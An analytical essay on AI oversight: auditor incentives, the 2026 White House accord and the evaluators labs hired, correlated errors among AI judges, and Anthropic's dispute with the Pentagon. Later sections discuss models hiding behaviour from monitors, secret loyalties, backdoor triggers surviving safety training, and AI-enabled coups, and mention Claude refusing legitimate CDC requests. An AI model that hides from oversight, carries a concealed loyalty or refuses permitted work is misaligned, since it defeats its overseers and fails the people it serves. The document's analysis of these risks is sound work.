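- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Another team returned to some of the factories and measured the same pollution again.

In the second year, auditors in the reformed group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

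Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate pollution, but the second team's measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers rather than making random errors. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites.

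Some audit firms worked in both groups and were more truthful under the new rules, so it is hard to blame the earlier false reports on incompetence or unusually dishonest firms. Because the economists made the three changes together, it is unclear how much each one contributed. They also didn't vary the number of auditors. The experiment shows that new rules can make an existing group of auditors far more honest, whereas extra competition in New York did not.

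### Too few auditors to punish

A shortage of auditors creates the opposite danger. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four accounting firms able to audit most of the largest multinational companies. In 2005, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to helping rich clients evade tax. US prosecutors settled for $456 million rather than taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared reducing the four firms to three. If a government won't let an auditor fail, the auditor has less to lose from misconduct, so L falls.

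AI evaluation could develop the same weakness. If METR lost its funding or reputation, the four developers whose internal models it has examined would all lose an experienced evaluator at the same time. METR is also an attractive target for thieves. In 2026, it disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A second evaluator of similar quality would be valuable even if it never found anything METR had missed, because developers and governments could then stop using either one and still have the other.

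### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly committed to external auditing of frontier AI by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text, so a company that would hire an auditor also wrote the terms.

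Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
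- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
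| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

These deadlines do not require an auditor to finish any work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and meet its promise before the auditor had examined any models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

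The promises are voluntary and carry no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord mentions possible future laws and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". For now, each company hires its own auditor, and the accord gives no government body the power to make a company hire a stricter auditor or obey its current one. This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, except that factories there had a legal duty to submit their audits.

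### Which evaluators the companies have brought in

Earlier in September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which goes further than a yearly audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with a letter of conditions, which the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum demanded the same access as an internal assessor, contact with the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. The forum also asked each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

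Both companies have since named evaluators:

| Developer | Evaluator | Main work | Important terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, with six staff | Risk assessments, using internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require some redactions |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
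| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, an interpretability company | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has an agreement with a fourth evaluator, Transluce. The other four signatories have until 31 December to hire an auditor.

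METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes it as similar to that of the company's own risk teams. METR can publish what it finds, but Anthropic can remove material in certain sensitive categories and decides what belongs in them. The four companies in METR's earlier assessment had a similar power, because each approved the non-public information METR could disclose about it.

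Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choices but argues that its agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator gets the access it needs for a particular assessment rather than an employee's general access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, which is a useful protection because readers would at least learn of the gap. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI than an independent check.

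The funding of this work raises further doubts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has many other clients, so V is small relative to its income and it could survive without Anthropic. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could hurt that business. The partnership's terms also seem to conflict with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists financial independence from the developer as a requirement. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

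METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers it too close to Anthropic, because some METR staff have strong social ties to AI developers' employees and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's candour about its ties counts in its favour, but it doesn't address Gyges's stronger argument, which is that METR lacks authority because Anthropic can withdraw any access it grants.

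### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would put private auditors under public control. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed could lose its licence. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a related system in which certification by an approved private body would give a developer some protection from lawsuits.

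Private verifiers could pay salaries that governments often cannot, and could change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. But if developers choose their own verifier, the market has the same structure as the one for New York's garages, and the reward for an easy pass is far larger. Legal protection would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. Licensing helps only if the government can tell that a verifier is too lenient before a disaster happens. Outcome targets work poorly for rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier may have a perfect record for years.

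### Rules that would make extra auditors useful

The simplest remedy is to take the choice away from the developer. If a public body assigns Norvane an auditor at random from a qualified pool, the auditor no longer loses future work by writing an unfavourable report. The probability q becomes zero and stays there as more firms join the pool. The body has to consider skill when assigning auditors, since an expert in biological weapons may be useless at testing a repair agent. Where a field has only three or four capable firms, it also has to exclude any that have recently worked for the developer or hope to soon.

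Developers can still provide the money, as long as they do not control who receives it. A levy based on the computing power each developer uses could go into a common fund, which would pay auditors fixed fees for fixed terms. The fund needs legal protection from ministers as well as from developers, or a government that wanted to misuse an AI system could cut off funding to the auditors most likely to object. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

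Re-checks would help even if developers kept the right to choose their auditors. If a second team repeated one audit in five and caught 80% of hidden faults, the chance that somebody exposes Norvane's auditor would rise from 10% to about 24%. Hiding the fault would then cost the auditor an average of $7.3 million instead of $3 million, which is more than the $6 million cost of reporting it when five rivals want the work.

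Re-checking is harder for AI than for a chimney, because no instrument can measure a model's true level of misalignment. A supervisor could plant known faults in a test copy of a model and see which auditors find them, as the university group did with 200 faults in a simulated grid. This would measure skill and effort, though an auditor that recognised the test might be diligent only during the test. The supervisor could reduce that risk by also repeating some real audits without warning.

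Finally, auditors need the right to publish without the developer's approval. An independent body could decide disputes over redactions, and developers would have to disclose every audit they commissioned, not just the most flattering one. Under these rules, a fourth or fifth auditor could bring a new method, re-check the others' work, or replace one that failed. But if developers choose and pay their auditors and edit the reports, additional auditors mostly make it easier for developers to switch after a bad report.

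## Do AI systems from different companies make different mistakes?

An extra auditor adds little if its AI models miss the same faults as other auditors' models. Powerful systems produce more text, code and logs than people can read, so checkers increasingly use AI models to examine other AI models. Hugging Face, for example, used AI models to sort the security alerts that exposed the July 2026 intrusion. If six groups test Norvane's repair agent with models that all overlook the relabelled alarms, the electricity companies learn no more about that fault than they would from one group.

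### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree, even if they are independent, because both are usually right. Suppose two independent models each get 90% of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions right. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those. They therefore give the same answer about 81.3% of the time. Two independent models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33.3% of the questions.

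Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A score near 1 means they almost always give the same answer, right or wrong. The two invented pairs below are equally similar by this measure, although one pair agrees far more often.

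| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81.3% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 64% | 33.3% | 0.46 |

The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options do not count as complete opposites.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine AI judges, models that mark other models' answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

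Every AI judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and one of Meta's Llama models as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An auditor's AI model may therefore be most lenient towards the mistakes it would make.

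The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. These results come from multiple-choice tests, and the correlation does not establish that greater capability makes models' mistakes more similar.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with the simpler measure of how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

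| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. On HELM, their estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors.

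Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a model to choose the top quarter for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, but the simulation shows that separate firms can end up making nearly the same decisions.

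The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

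These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that number in different ways. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

### How many opinions three judges are worth

The most relevant evidence on newer models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared the judges' choices with trusted labels. They then used a standard formula to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

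effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

| Judges | Questions | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Safety | 0.60 | 1.4 |
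| Those three and three Gemini models | Safety | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| Those six and five small open-weight models | Safety | 0.25 | 3.1 |

Weaker models can be useful as additional checkers, but they do not always improve a majority vote. The small models were less accurate than the first three but made different mistakes. Adding them to the six frontier models raised the vote's accuracy on the safety questions from 67% to 71%. On the general questions, the first three models alone did better than the mixed group of eleven.

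*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

The evidence is mixed on how much more independent errors are when models come from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between three Gemini models (0.40) and frontier models from different companies (0.42). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear difference between families when small models estimated unknown quantities.

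Using several models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

### When every model is wrong

A fault escapes detection only if every checker misses it, and comparing checkers two at a time cannot show how often that happens. Suppose checkers A, B and C each miss two of four faults, and any two of them have exactly one missed fault in common. Both patterns below fit that description:

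| Fault | Who misses it in the first pattern | Who misses it in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

The first pattern has one fault that everybody misses, and the second has none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point more generally and measures how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail together. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

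For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A vote can therefore overrule a correct warning. If one of six AI models flags Norvane's agent, it would be safer for an engineer to look into the alarm than to accept the other five models' verdict, though this would mean investigating more false alarms.

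### Predicting which models will fail together

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For every pair of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two answers together, which is greater when the answers share more patterns. They then removed the part of the saving that came only from the answers using similar characters, regardless of order.

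Models whose answers differed more by this measure chose fewer of the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The correlation was modest, at −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning, but it was negative on all ten. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. The method needs only a model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

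### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that measured similarity depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. The two 2025 studies based that expectation on accuracy or random guessing and ignored the difficulty of each question.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two independent models each get 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, so each has an overall accuracy of 50%. Based on overall accuracy alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. They actually match on 82%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in each half. The simple measure would therefore give them a similarity of (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, even though the models are independent.

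When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the correlations in the HELM data shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, this method counts the questions they miss as hard and hides the similarity. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, for example, those models appeared almost unrelated, and the similarity returned as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the HELM correlations shrank because difficulty explained the shared mistakes or because the method hid a shared weakness. The Hugging Face data, which covers a wider range of developers, still showed some similarity between models with shared origins.

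Other studies measured difficulty without using the models they were testing. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human readers of each question, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the nine judges' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of weaker models. When they adjusted for these, the correlation between frontier judges stayed the same on general questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on safety questions. Difficulty therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

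The transformers overheat either way, but the remedy depends on why the models miss the relabelled alarms. If the alarms are hard for any model to spot, the electricity companies need better evidence, such as raw sensor readings. If the models miss them because of similar training, a differently trained model might help.

### Why models might make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same errors and omissions. They also use similar architectures, fine-tune their models to please human raters, and compare them on the same tests. Researchers have not established how much each of these causes contributes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more with capability among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training contributes to the similarity. But when Hossain and colleagues applied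 one common training method to three small models, the correlation between their errors fell slightly.

Another possible cause is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that large AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and that academics use it in research. A student model can pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found in experiments that students resembled their teachers more closely when the teachers had made more errors in training.

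Distillation between companies became a diplomatic dispute on 8 September 2026, when three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. MeriTalk names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

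China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, and that the United States was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

If the accusations are accurate, Chinese open-weight models may be less independent as checkers than they appear, even though they have separate owners and suppliers. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in its investigation, and the model would have been just as useful there if Z.AI had trained it on American models' outputs. But an organisation that wanted a second opinion on an American model's judgement would have to test whether GLM-5.2 made different mistakes.

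### From test questions to dangerous faults

These studies give good reason to doubt that models from three companies provide three independent opinions. They do not measure how often all three would miss a dangerous fault. Most of the tests have short answers and a known solution, while an auditor may have to search months of logs without knowing what is wrong. Even on the safety questions, judges only had to choose between two written answers.

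In practice, checkers could be more independent than the test results suggest, because they can give their models different tools and records and have people investigate anything odd. They could also be less independent, because a misaligned system might learn to hide its behaviour from the kind of model that usually inspects it. A single technique may also defeat several checkers, as Zou and colleagues' attack text often worked on several companies' chatbots. Even very different models would fail together if they all read the same falsified record.

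A more direct test would give every checker's AI model the simulated grid with 200 planted faults and record which faults each one missed. If two models each missed the same 60 faults, using both would find no more than using one. If their misses were independent, they would have only 18 missed faults in common on average, and together they would find 182.

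## Can one company's refusal stop a misuse?

When the user intends the harm, as the minister does in the Norvane example, refusal matters more than detection. The best-documented test of a refusal began in early 2026, when Anthropic would not drop two limits on how the US military could use its models.

### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and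 that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

The government held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. The dispute tests what happens when a supplier refuses a powerful customer, although it was about contract terms rather than a particular operation, and people disagree about whether every lawful autonomous weapon would be a misuse.

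| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing any business with the company; OpenAI announces its own deal with the Pentagon |
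| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules 2–1 for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Under Hegseth's January order, any replacement for Anthropic was supposed to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

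The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would do that. The broader 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant under that wording, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

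The rulings conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, but the Washington majority found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The August ruling left the second designation in place. In September, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

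### Is a supplier's control over its model a security risk?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

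Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission in real time before making an exception to either restriction. If so, the military had a practical reason to object, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model already in military use because it loses access once the Pentagon deploys Claude, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). It also cannot see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

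The Washington majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of the model, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. This concern is reasonable because a developer that can train a model to refuse an illegal attack could also train it to fail during a lawful one, and testers might not notice.

But the same is true of a developer that accepts all the Pentagon's terms, because signing a contract does not remove a hidden fault. With a written restriction, the customer at least knows what to expect. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" limits. Buying from several developers would protect the military better against a failure by any one of them, though it would make each developer's refusal easier to ignore.

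### What a refusal costs the customer

The harder a supplier is to replace, the more its refusal hurts the customer. Suppose the minister values a blackout at 100. If a rival's agent would do the job 90% as well, and waiting for it would reduce the value by another 5, the minister loses only 15 when Norvane refuses. If nobody else sells a suitable agent, the minister loses the full 100.

Trump allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the government could not switch overnight but expected to finish within that time. Such a delay can still be valuable because it gives courts, journalists and legislators time to act.

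The government was also less willing to give up a model it could not easily get elsewhere. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the California order, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos that month, while the government was defending the designation in court.

A supplier that refuses may also lose more than the contract itself. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In the model of media capture, a politician has to pay every outlet to stay silent, whereas a government can warn every supplier at once by publicly punishing one. Lin concluded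 that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

Having more developers does little to protect their ability to refuse if one customer can punish them all. If seeing a company punished for refusing lowers each of six developers' chance of refusing from 70% to 40%, the chance that all six refuse falls from 12% to 0.4%. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and being labelled a threat.

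### Rivals as a refuge for staff and customers

Rivals weaken a company's refusal, but they also make it easier for individuals to refuse. An engineer who won't work on the minister's plan can leave Norvane for a competitor, and customers who approve of a company's stand can move their business to it. When the Washington court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation, its order referred to evidence that Anthropic had gained customers by refusing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Such gains could offset part of the punishment.

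In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity to support Anthropic, a competitor, while OpenAI was taking on Pentagon work. This shows that staff can still speak out when their company agrees to such work, but the brief did not stop OpenAI's deal.

Staff can sometimes change their employer's decision. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The programme continued with other contractors.

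### The strength of a dominant supplier

A dominant developer's refusal would be much harder to get around, but its help would also be much more useful. If each developer has the earlier 70% chance of refusing, a sole developer helps the minister 30% of the time, while at least one of six interchangeable developers helps 88% of the time.

If the harm would be equally bad in both cases, having one developer is safer than having six. But a sole developer might give the minister a system that nobody else can match, while one of six could provide only what its rivals also have. On these numbers, having a sole developer becomes more dangerous once its help would cause about three times as much harm as help from one of six. And if the sole developer's own leaders want to seize power, refusing outside customers would not stop them.

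Being hard to replace does not protect a company from the government, either. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Lin thought the threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as dangerous and the second as essential. As bargaining tactics, though, they suit different markets. A government can more easily exclude a supplier when good substitutes exist, and has more reason to compel it when there are none. A sole developer would therefore need legal protection against compulsion for its refusal to be effective.

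### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has usually needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them and technicians to keep services running, and these people can refuse, as a company can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, so a small group could seize power with fewer people's cooperation. Anthropic's two restrictions concern this kind of work, because fighting a war and watching a population have both required many people.

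The paper describes three ways this could happen:

- **Loyalty to leaders.** A head of state or company replaces human staff with AI systems built to obey that leader, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody trains AI systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person or group. If these systems help to build later ones, they might pass the loyalty on.
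- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others can respond.

Concentration makes secret loyalties and exclusive access more dangerous. If one developer supplied the army, the tax office and the electricity grid, a single secret loyalty could affect all three. Using several developers would limit the damage, as long as their models did not share the same hidden fault. Exclusive access is also less likely when several developers are close to the frontier. Competition does less to stop an army from obeying its leader too readily, because that could happen whichever developer supplied its AI.

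AI could make it easier to seize power long before it can replace everyone involved, even if it cannot yet do the physical work of most soldiers. If a crackdown once needed 10,000 people and AI cuts the number to 500, the organiser can choose the 500 most loyal.

It may also be difficult to plant a secret loyalty without colleagues or auditors noticing. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hidden triggers for hostile behaviour, and the triggers survived safety training. This suggests that a secret loyalty could persist once created, but it does not show that its creator could hide it from the rest of a company, since the researchers planted their triggers openly.

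Another objection is that a leader would have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on an online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that if an AI seized a country for someone and then handed over power, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. But the reader also argues that a misaligned system could easily keep power for itself in such an attempt, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control it. Those people might be the same ones whose refusal could stop a coup.

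Sharing advanced AI among more organisations would make exclusive access harder to achieve. It would also give more people the means to cause harm, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

### Refusal by the model itself

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, as some of those people would. But identical copies tend to make the same decision. Suppose 1,000 officers receive an illegal order and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. About 100 will refuse. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model replace them, and there is a 10% chance that its training makes it refuse. There is then a 90% chance that every copy obeys. Good training could make all 1,000 refuse, which no army could guarantee, but anyone able to retrain the model could undo that.

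Models can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help the agency complete its work. The government used the incident in court as evidence against the company. The majority in the Washington appeals court said that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

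Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, relied less on the model to enforce Anthropic's rules. A monitor recorded risk scores for prompts, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Only the contract banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. A user who secretly broke the contract might therefore have met no resistance unless the model's training led it to refuse.

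Training the restrictions into the model would be a stronger safeguard, but it would give the developer more power over the customer. It would also add to the government's fear of what Lawfare describes as undisclosed guardrails. Publishing the rules would partly address this, because customers could plan around them and outsiders could test whether a model follows them.

The hardest cases arise when the developer, the customer and the government disagree about what is legitimate. 80,000 Hours suggests that military AI should have principles against attacking civilians, and that extreme actions should need several independent authorisations. Each person asked to authorise an action could then refuse, even if AI did most of the work. 80,000 Hours also recommends that developers restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction, because staff could use them to avoid the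 refusals built into the public version.

### The government's power over every supplier

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also stop a developer from releasing a model. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework to review the most capable models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the controls led to both models being withdrawn from the public. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

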